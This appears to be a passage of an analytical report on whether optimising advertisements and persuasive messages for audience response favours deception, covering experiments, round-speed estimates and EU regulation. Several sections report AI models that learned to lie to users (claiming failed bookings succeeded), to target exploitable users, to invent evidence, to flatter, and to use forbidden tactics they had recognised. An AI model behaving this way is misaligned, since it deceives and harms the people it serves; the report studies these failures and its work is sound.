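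### The missing test of several rounds

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that compared random, human-written and model-written variants over several rounds of rewriting and testing with real people. Published studies cover parts of this process. Companies may have run the full comparison without publishing it.

Some of the studies ran many rounds but had no live audience. Reedi and colleagues evolved their debate prompts with models as judges, and Ye and colleagues replayed old Upworthy data without writing new headlines.

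The tournament run by Hackenburg and colleagues had four rounds with real people, but it selected persuaders instead of texts. Of the 1,154 people who entered, the best performers in each round advanced, and 87 of the top performers took part in the main experiment. They moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited people. Selection doesn't explain all of this difference, because the top performers also got about three hours of practice in the tournament and competed for larger prizes. The rounds sorted the entrants but produced no new variants from the winners.

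The coaching of the debaters is closer to adaptation. After their first set of conversations, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a program that showed how much each conversation had changed the other person's view and what a model would have written at any point. In their next conversations, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have improved at all. This was one round of human writers learning from real reactions, and no matching test had a model learn from the same feedback.

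Baidu's successive production models also resemble several rounds, since each was trained using reactions to earlier advertisements. But the company changed the underlying model or the training method each time, so the gains can't be credited to accumulated reactions. The same problem arises with any platform that upgrades its model while collecting new clicks.

The Facebook test of AdLlama doesn't show that a second round would gain as much as the first, so its 6.7% gain can't be compounded to predict that ten rounds would nearly double the click-through rate. Readers may also become harder to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that a model's influence declined as participants went through a series of questions with it, while human persuaders' influence stayed stable. The researchers think this is probably because people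 became used to the model's style.

A large platform would have enough traffic to run the missing experiment. Testing ten variants from each of three sources over five rounds, with 10,000 views per variant in each round, would take 1.5 million views. Another 124,000 views for each source's final winner would be enough to distinguish click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. Those views would have to come from new readers to avoid the winner's curse. Upworthy's tests used almost 300 times as many views as the whole experiment would need.

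## Whether selection for response favours deception

A false line can win a test without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose one in ten of the lines a model writes for the bicycle shop contains a false claim, such as "Only two places left" when the diary is empty. Suppose also that the claim raises a line's underlying click-through rate by one standard deviation. If the shop measures those rates without error for ten lines and keeps the best, the winner will be false 29% of the time. With 100 lines, the winner will be false 52% of the time, even though the model writes false lines at the same rate, because the shop is selecting more strongly.

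The Price equation applies here if the trait is whether a line is false. The selection term is positive if false lines draw more response than true ones, and the transmission term is positive if rewriting adds false claims more often than it removes them. Telling a model to be truthful changes only the transmission term, so any false lines it still writes keep their advantage with readers. Penalising deception instead changes the selection term.

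### When honest text wins

The argument that selection for response favours deception assumes that deception raises the measured response and that nothing penalises it. One of these assumptions is often wrong, for example when customers can easily check a claim. A customer who clicks on "Only two places left" and finds an empty online diary may leave without booking, so the false line could bring in fewer bookings than an honest one even if it gets more clicks. A false claim that the shop's grease lasts twice as long is much safer for the advertiser, because it is harder to check.

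Repeat dealings also favour honesty. Suppose an honest claim brings in 100 customers who each visit four times, while a false one brings in 110, but those who discover the falsehood visit only once. The false claim produces fewer visits in total if more than about 12% of its customers find out. A campaign in the last week before an election lacks this incentive to be honest because it doesn't depend on repeat dealings.

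Neither condition helps if the shop selects by clicks. It has to select by what customers do once they know the consequences, such as asking for a refund or visiting again.

### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played the audience by taking on a series of characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and choosing between two texts as each character would.

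One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the texts the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what audience members thought of each text. GPT-4o then checked the results with yes-or-no questions. It classified a text as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, and as misrepresentation if it would probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice.

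The table shows the main results, which El and Zou also presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Gains are in percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model's texts, so a 6.3% gain in sales means the trained model's pitch won about 56.3% of the time.

| Task and gain | Problem | Before training | After training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 6.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% of texts | 2.60% | 14.0% |
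| Elections, 4.9% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections, 4.9% | Populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Social media, 7.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Social media, 7.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

The sales and election rows combine results from different versions of the models. Using results from the same version changes little. Llama trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales with 14.0% more misrepresentation, and 4.9 points in elections with 26.2% more disinformation.

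The rise in deceptive marketing is only about three pitches in every thousand, and it may be due to chance. Three runs of the untrained model gave rates between 1.76% and 2.54%, and three runs of the trained model gave rates between 2.54% and 2.73%. The rise in social media disinformation is much clearer, because the rate nearly tripled and barely varied between runs.

Deception also can't account for most of the gain in sales. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as deceptive. Even if all of these won, they would add only 1.3 points to an even split, but the actual gain was 5.9. The rest must have come from other changes in the writing, unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception. On social media, the same calculation attributes at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points to deception.

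Other results in the paper point the opposite way. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% with text feedback. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and location, popularity rose about as much. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

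A simulated shopper never receives the product and can't return it, so these experiments leave out two of the conditions that favour honest text. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims. They also tested one trained model's sales pitches on people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%), so the gain in response carried over to human readers. But like the simulated shoppers, these participants saw only the text, and the test didn't measure whether they preferred the deceptive pitches.

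Deception increased far more in an experiment where the audience couldn't check anything. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor had a list of evidence that the simulated juror couldn't see. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for raising the juror's estimate of the chance of guilt, which started at 10%. Qwen3-4B raised this estimate by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. It invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards.

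Training against a more sceptical juror made the model use false information more often. It did so in nearly all trials after training against a juror who started at 10%, compared with 73% after training against one who started at 50%. The model also became worse at recognising its own inventions when the researchers asked it whether a claim was true. Some of the false claims may therefore have been errors that the training rewarded, rather than deliberate deception.

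### Training on users' approval

A model that learns from its users can learn which of them it can mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

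In another task, users discussed harmful habits such as drug use, and some rated the model more highly when it encouraged those habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had told the model that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the effect persisted without that hint. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

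An advertiser who keeps the line that gets the most responses from each group of readers could get the same result. A misleading line might do best only among people who are anxious about money, so the complaint rate across the whole audience would hardly change.

Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and designed the users' feedback to be exploitable. Their study had no real users, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers.

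OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

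User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small test, users seemed to like the new model, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update on the strength of the users' response, but began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

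The case shows that a signal based on real approval can favour a model that its developer considers harmful. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a test that separates their effects, so the case doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ratings. Sycophancy is also a different failing from inventing facts, although in both the model tells people what they respond to instead of what is true.

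### Persuasion without lies

If falsehood were inherently more persuasive, models should be better at promoting false beliefs than at correcting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

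That result weakens the hope that truth wins by itself, but it also shows no clear advantage for lying. Making more false claims didn't obviously help either. Among three newer models that argued for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of false claims, 41%, and raised belief by 23 points. Grok 4 raised it by 21 points with 82% false claims, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

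Truth did better when measured by what people were willing to share. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion of participants who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it had little effect. Selecting messages by how often people pass them on might therefore favour honest ones more than selecting them by their effect on private belief.

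Honest methods also raise response. In Wei and colleagues' trials, logical argument was among the tactics most closely associated with large changes in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and false information. The most effective prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments was an instruction to use facts and evidence, although it made the most persuasive models less accurate. Baidu's advertising model improved on both conversions and compliance, but the company had rewarded it for both.

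### What honesty costs

Instructions to be truthful work well as long as nothing selects against them. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its case for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the model's effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect fell much less when the model argued against the theories, from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

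The remaining 4.6 points came partly from misleading people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The bicycle shop could do the same with "Brake failure can kill", which is true but misleads an owner whose brakes are fine. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately would approve it.

Instructions are much weaker under selection. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source, but disinformation still rose. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors a list of forbidden tactics and in some versions first trained them on honest examples. Before reinforcement learning, the best examples cut the number of deceptive or coercive tactics per trial by 45% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. But both models soon returned to such tactics when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. Sometimes they identified the forbidden tactics in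 their written reasoning and used them anyway.

Training the models to detect invented evidence made them almost perfectly accurate at it but left the number of forbidden tactics nearly unchanged.

A penalty in the score had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic that a judging model found, on a scale where the largest possible change in the sceptical juror's belief was 0.9. Use of these tactics fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. But training with the penalty increased the change in the juror's belief by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% without it. When training started from honest examples written by a stronger model, the larger model gained 48% in persuasion and its use of forbidden tactics fell by 60%.

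Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalised a simulated estate agent for how far the buyer's beliefs about a house ended up from the truth. The error fell from 0.49 for a standard model to 0.11, and task success fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The penalty may not explain the whole loss of success, because one version trained only for success also scored 0.40. Another version, which imitated a filtered set of conversations, reduced the error to 0.25 and scored 0.52 for success.

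How much honesty reduces a model's persuasiveness may depend on the method used to make it honest, as well as on the audience. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that, in a simulated sales conversation, adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced its sales. At the same level of honesty, however, this method gave better sales than changing the prompt.

Selection can also still favour whatever a penalty's checker misses. In the example of 100 lines, suppose a checker removes eight of the ten false ones before the test. Only about 2% of the remaining lines are false, but the winner is still false about 16% of the time. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.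 In Wei and colleagues' trials, the penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

Measuring the outcome later avoids the need to recognise each deceptive tactic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on simulated customers' ratings. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the purchase met their needs. The researchers then tested both with 200 people, who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

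| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Using the later signal barely lowered immediate approval. It could still reduce sales, because an assistant that truthfully says no television in the shop has 8K resolution can lose the sale even if its rating holds up. A retailer that chooses between assistants by same-day sales would still prefer the deceptive one, unless it also counts returns.

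Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes during training, but a publisher who relies on real refunds or repeat orders has to wait for them. For some messages, the outcome never becomes clear. A customer soon discovers that a television lacks 8K resolution, but a voter may never learn whether a campaign's claim about a tax plan was true.

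## How fast the complete process could run

The duration of one round is the sum of four delays:

round = writing + approval + exposure + outcome delay

Writing ends when a batch of variants is ready, and approval ends when someone has checked and published it. Exposure time in days is the number of views the test needs divided by the number available per day. The outcome delay is the time between the last view and the reaction the publisher uses to choose between variants. This delay is close to zero for clicks, days or weeks for sales, and months for a lasting change of opinion.

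A language model mainly reduces the time spent writing. It can't make readers arrive sooner or customers decide faster, so the other three delays limit how much it can speed up each round. If writing takes three days of a five-day round, a model that writes instantly makes rounds 2.5 times as fast, but saving the same three days from a twelve-day round makes rounds only a third faster.

A human writer can save some of this time by preparing the next batch while readers see the current one, but each batch then builds on results that are one round old.

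### Three sources of variants and one audience

Suppose the bicycle shop tests ten lines per round, with 10,000 views each, on a platform that supplies 100,000 views a day. The current line has a click-through rate of 1.0%. The table compares three ways of producing the ten lines.

| | Random edits | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (assumed) | minutes | 3 days | minutes |
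| Approval (assumed) | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Exposure (assumed traffic) | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Round, selecting by clicks | 2 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Gain per round, in percentage points | about 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Gain per day | about 0 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Round, if the outcome takes a week (assumed) | 9 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| Gain per day, if the outcome takes a week | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

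The gains also depend on assumptions about draft quality. Drafts from the writer and the model both average 0.05 points worse than the current line, but the writer's have a spread of 0.15 points and the model's only 0.12, because models tend to repeat themselves. Random edits average 0.30 points worse with a spread of 0.10, so even the best of ten is usually worse than the line it would replace.

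If the shop selects by clicks, the model improves the advertisement about 60% faster than the writer does. If the shop waits a week to count bookings, the writer improves it slightly faster, because the writer's better drafts matter more than the three days the model saves. If the shop selects by clicks and lets the model publish without approval, each of the model's rounds takes one day, and it improves the advertisement about three times as fast as the writer does.

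### The size of the audience

Distinguishing a click-through rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% takes 248,000 views across the two lines combined. An advertiser with 10,000 views a week needs about 25 weeks to collect them, while one with a million a week needs less than two days. The next table adds the same assumed three days of writing and one day of approval to the collection time.

| Views per week | Human writer | Model with approval | Model without approval |
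|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 178 days | 175 days | 174 days |
| 100,000 | 21 days | 18 days | 17 days |
| 1 million | 5.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 days |
| 10 million | 4.2 days | 1.2 days | 4 hours |

A language model makes rounds about 2% faster for the smallest advertiser and 3.6 times as fast for the largest, or 24 times as fast without approval. Platforms and large advertisers gain more because readers arrive so quickly that writing and approval take up most of each round. In practice they may not run rounds as short as four hours, since a test that short reaches only people who are online at that time of day.

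A small advertiser can still learn something by testing bigger differences. With 10,000 views in a week, split between two lines, it can reliably detect a rise from 3.1% to a little over 4%. With a million views, the same test can detect a rise to 3.2%. The small advertiser therefore has more use for a model that proposes very different appeals than for one that makes small edits to a line.

Predicting which lines will do well helps most when views are scarce, so it narrows the gap between tests with few views and tests with many. In an example with assumed numbers, ten lines share a week's views, their true click rates average 3.2% with a spread of 0.15 percentage points, and a predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those rates. With 10,000 views, picking the winner using both predictions and clicks, instead of clicks alone, doubles its expected lead over the average line from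 0.06 to 0.12 points. With a million views, the lead is about 0.22 points with or without predictions.

Few small advertisers have the data to train such a predictor, but a platform can pool the results of all its customers. Meta did this for AdLlama, training its reward model on past advertisements from many companies. Jiang and colleagues classed an advertiser as new if its earlier advertisements had received fewer than 1,000 views in total. Such an advertiser could learn almost nothing from its own clicks, but it could still use a model trained on other advertisers' clicks.

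Pooling helps a new advertiser only if what worked for others also works for them. In American political advertising, features that seemed to help in one election often didn't in the next. Retraining the shared model also takes time. Meta released the first model for its text tool on 23 November 2023, and the trial of AdLlama ended 22 weeks later. At that pace, a platform would update the model about twice a year, though campaigns using it could run many rounds between updates. Pooling also makes small advertisers more dependent on the platform, which keeps the data and decides who can use the model.

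### When each round gains less than the last

The 6.7% gain from AdLlama came from a single round of learning, and nobody has published how much a second round would add. Three scenarios, which are not forecasts, show how much depends on the size of that second gain.

If ten rounds each raised response by 6.7%, the total rise would be 91%, which would take a click-through rate from 3.1% to 5.9%. If the first gain were 6.7% and each later gain were four fifths of the one before, ten rounds would add 34%. If each later gain were half the one before, ten rounds would add 14%, and the click-through rate would level off near 3.5%. In this last case the first three rounds would add 12%, so further rounds would hardly be worth running.

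Shrinking gains also make rounds longer, because halving a difference quadruples the number of views needed to detect it. In the halving scenario, the first test needs about 250,000 views, the second 830,000 and the third 3.2 million. A fourth would need almost 13 million to detect an improvement of less than 1%.

The table combines these figures to estimate how long the three worthwhile rounds would take. It again assumes that each round takes three days of writing and one of approval, that clicks are the signal, and that each round produces one new line that beats the old one by exactly the stated gain.

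| Views per week | Human writer | Model with approval | Model without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 313 days | 304 days | 301 days |
| 1 million | 42 days | 33 days | 30 days |
| 10 million | 15 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 100 million | 12 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

On these assumptions, replacing the writer with a model makes the whole process about 1.3 times as fast for an advertiser with a million views a week and 2.5 times as fast for one with ten million. Only an advertiser with an enormous audience and no approval step gets a speed-up of about 40 times. An advertiser with 10,000 views a week would need more than eight years with any of the three methods.

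The estimate depends most on how certain the publisher wants to be about which version is better. A publisher who accepts the likelier winner from a much smaller test spends less time showing the versions to people, so the model's faster writing speeds up the whole process more. Better drafts from the model would also increase the speed-up, and worse ones could cancel it.

If gains do shrink this quickly, being faster gives only a temporary lead. With ten million views a week, the model's user finishes the three rounds nine days before the writer's employer. Once the employer has finished too, both sides' advertisements do equally well. Speed has lasting value only if readers' reactions keep changing, so that advertisements have to keep adapting.

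### How quickly advertisements wear out

Readers' reactions change, partly because the same people see the same advertisement repeatedly. Advertisers call the resulting fall in response wear-out or creative fatigue. Estimates of how fast it happens depend heavily on what researchers measure.

A program that selects by clicks could drop a line while repetition is still improving readers' opinion of the product, because clicks fall off sooner than attitudes do. *A gradual approach for maximising user conversion without compromising experience* (2019) cites research from 2003 in which click-through usually declined after the first exposure and dropped further after the third. In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, people's attitude was most favourable after about ten exposures, and their memory of the advertisement was still improving at the eighth.

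The ten-exposure figure is disputed. According to WARC, a marketing research service, a later study by Jennifer Lee Burton and colleagues reached different results from the older meta-analyses. The researchers think the growing number of media in people's lives may be part of the reason, and they criticise planners who still aim for three to ten exposures out of habit.

Wear-out also varies between advertisements. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019) cites an analysis of large online natural experiments that found uneven wear-out, and a laboratory experiment in which high-quality advertisements didn't wear out at all. In *Creative Fatigue*, a guide for advertisers, Jon Loomer mentions a 2022 study by Meta that suggested a 45% drop in performance after four exposures, but he warns that this average ignores the time between exposures and where the advertisement appeared. Loomer (2026)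 also describes a business that spent nearly $1,000 a day on the same two advertisements for two years and found them more effective at the end. That is one anecdote, but it is a reason not to replace a working line on a fixed schedule.

A line's click-through rate can fall because readers are tired of it, or because the targeting or the platform's auctions have changed. Shaw (2025), in *Creative Fatigue Screening with Path Signatures*, tested an automatic warning system on 264 simulated advertising histories. It caught 68 of the 72 cases of fatigue, typically six days after the decline began, but it also raised an alarm in 60 of the 192 histories without fatigue, so almost half of its alarms were false. A search that relied on these warnings and ran a round every two days would go through three rounds between the start of a decline and the typical warning, and would often replace lines that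 readers weren't tired of.

Predictors can miss wear-out too. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) shows that a model ignoring the time since a person last saw an advertisement overestimates the response of people who saw it recently. A reward model that reads only the text also misses wear-out, because the text is the same at the first showing and the tenth.

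Local ads wear out sooner than national ones. If the bicycle shop's 100,000 daily views go to 50,000 people in one town (an assumed number), each person sees the shop's advertising twice a day and has seen it more than three times by the end of the second day. A national advertiser can spread the same number of views over people who have never seen the line.

### When change rewards the fastest publisher

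If lines wear out, a publisher who replaces them faster gets more clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh line gets 20% more clicks than a worn-out one and loses half of its remaining advantage every week. A publisher who replaces the line every two days keeps an average advantage of 18%. Replacing it every five days keeps 16%, every three weeks 8%, and every 25 weeks about 1%. Unlike the lead in the halving scenario, these differences last throughout the campaign.

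The two-day and five-day intervals are the model's and the writer's round lengths in the first table, so the model's speed adds about two percentage points here. A small advertiser can gain far more by skipping the test. If wear-out is the problem, a new line of ordinary quality may beat a winning line that people have seen too often, and a model can supply a new one every few days without using any views for testing. Varying the wording seems to help, though the evidence is weak. In the 2003 research, according to *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection*, a varied advertisement got more clicks than a repeated one, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant.

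New wording stops helping once readers have learned to recognise the tactic behind it. A reader who has found three "last chance" offers still open a month later will probably distrust the fourth, however it is phrased. There is little direct evidence of such learning. In one earlier experiment, a model's influence on people declined over a series of questions, probably because they got used to its style. If readers learn to discount a whole type of appeal, a search that keeps rewriting the same appeal will stop producing gains, and the publisher will need to find a different one.

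When competitors copy a winning line, it loses its advantage sooner and its tactic reaches more readers. The competitors also skip testing, the most expensive part of the round. A rival can't see the bicycle shop's click counts, but an advertisement that has run for months is probably doing well, and a model can adapt it within minutes. Copying helps small advertisers catch up with large ones, who pay for the tests. A large advertiser stays ahead only if it finds new winners faster than others copy the old ones, which Upworthy eventually failed to do.

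A change in a platform's ranking can increase the advantage of fast testing or remove it. If the platform starts to favour shorter texts, for example, everyone's old test results become less reliable, and the publishers with the most traffic find out first what works now. If the platform demotes a tactic outright, as Facebook did with Upworthy's style of headline, further testing won't make that tactic work.

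*NextAds* (2026) proposes taking adaptation much further, with a system that would revise a video advertisement between showings to the same person. It would change the opening, pace or tone according to how that person had reacted, and switch to a new message before the old one became tiresome. Each version would then be shown only once. A single view gives almost no information about which version is better, so the system could learn slowly even while running very fast. Nearly all the guidance for its revisions would have to come from predictions trained on other people's reactions.

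### Steps that a platform or regulator could slow

A waiting period greatly slows the largest advertisers but hardly affects small ones. In the earlier example, an advertiser with ten million views a week could run about 2,100 rounds a year if its model published automatically. One day of human approval per round would cut this to about 310. The advertiser with 10,000 views a week would run two rounds a year either way.

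Approval also lets someone check whether a line is true, which readers often can't do. Meta's advertising tool keeps this step. A system like *NextAds* couldn't, because nobody can approve a change made between two showings. Its operator could only approve claims in advance and inspect samples afterwards. Human approval also works only if the person reads carefully, and a marketer who faces fifty new lines every morning may stop reading them.

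A platform could slow outside advertisers by releasing results less often. If it published click counts once a week, even the largest advertiser could use new results to revise its ads only about 52 times a year. The delay would not slow the platform's own models, because they learn from the same data before anyone else sees it, so it could widen the platform's lead.

An inspector needs the same records that the search uses: every draft, its parent, its score and the reason for dropping it. The inspector could then check whether false claims are more common among the winners than among all the drafts, which would mean that selection favours false claims.

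The metric used to select persuasive content affects both how the content evolves and how fast. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. A platform that selected advertisements by refunds or repeat purchases instead of clicks would remove part of that incentive, but each round of selection would take longer because refunds and repeat purchases happen later than clicks.

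### What European law covers now

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The ban applies only when four conditions are met. Someone must sell, supply or use the AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

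The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns deceptive techniques because they improve its performance. They also mention training on human feedback that a system can exploit through manipulation. Selecting content by clicks can produce the same result. If the manipulation is incidental, the company avoids the ban only if it has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

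Most advertising still falls outside the ban. The non-binding guidelines call for a narrow reading and don't treat ordinary advertising as manipulative in itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective. A garage that advertises "Only two places left" when it has no bookings is deceiving customers, but someone who books a brake service a week early as a result has hardly suffered significant harm.

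Consumer law is stricter about such a line. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it doesn't require significant harm. According to the European Commission, the EU's top court has held that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so a true but alarming line about brake failure could also break the rules.

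The directive protects consumers, not voters, but a separate regulation on political advertising requires disclosure. That regulation allows online targeting only with personal data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose, and it bans profiling based on sensitive data. These restrictions make it harder to select a different message for each narrow group, but a campaign can still test messages on the public as a whole.

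On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the consumer directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would ban traders from designing online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. The rules could then apply to messages that a platform selects because they keep people scrolling, even if nobody buys anything.

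The proposal is narrower on personal targeting, where it would ban profiling-based advertisements only if they use sensitive data or knowingly target children. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on advertising does not include it. A system that learned which 2% of its users it could mislead, as one did in an experiment with simulated users, might therefore fall outside that article, though the general rules on unfair practices could still apply.

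The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users.

The AI Act also makes model-written text somewhat easier to trace. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers of generative AI systems already on the market before August have had to mark their output, including text, in machine-readable form since 2 December 2026. The requirement already applied to newer systems. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt, which might include a tool that lightly rewrites an advertiser's own line. A mark shows that a machine wrote a text,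 but not how many variants were rejected or what reaction the selection was based on.

Enforcement has just begun. National authorities enforce the ban on manipulation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the first test of the rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories, which is a separate issue from persuasion.

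Lawmakers also adapt in rounds, but each round takes much longer. Only the legislature can change the current directive's list of banned practices. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add deceptive interface designs to the new list by itself, which should be faster. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole list, not only its digital part. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would not apply until twelve months after it entered into force.
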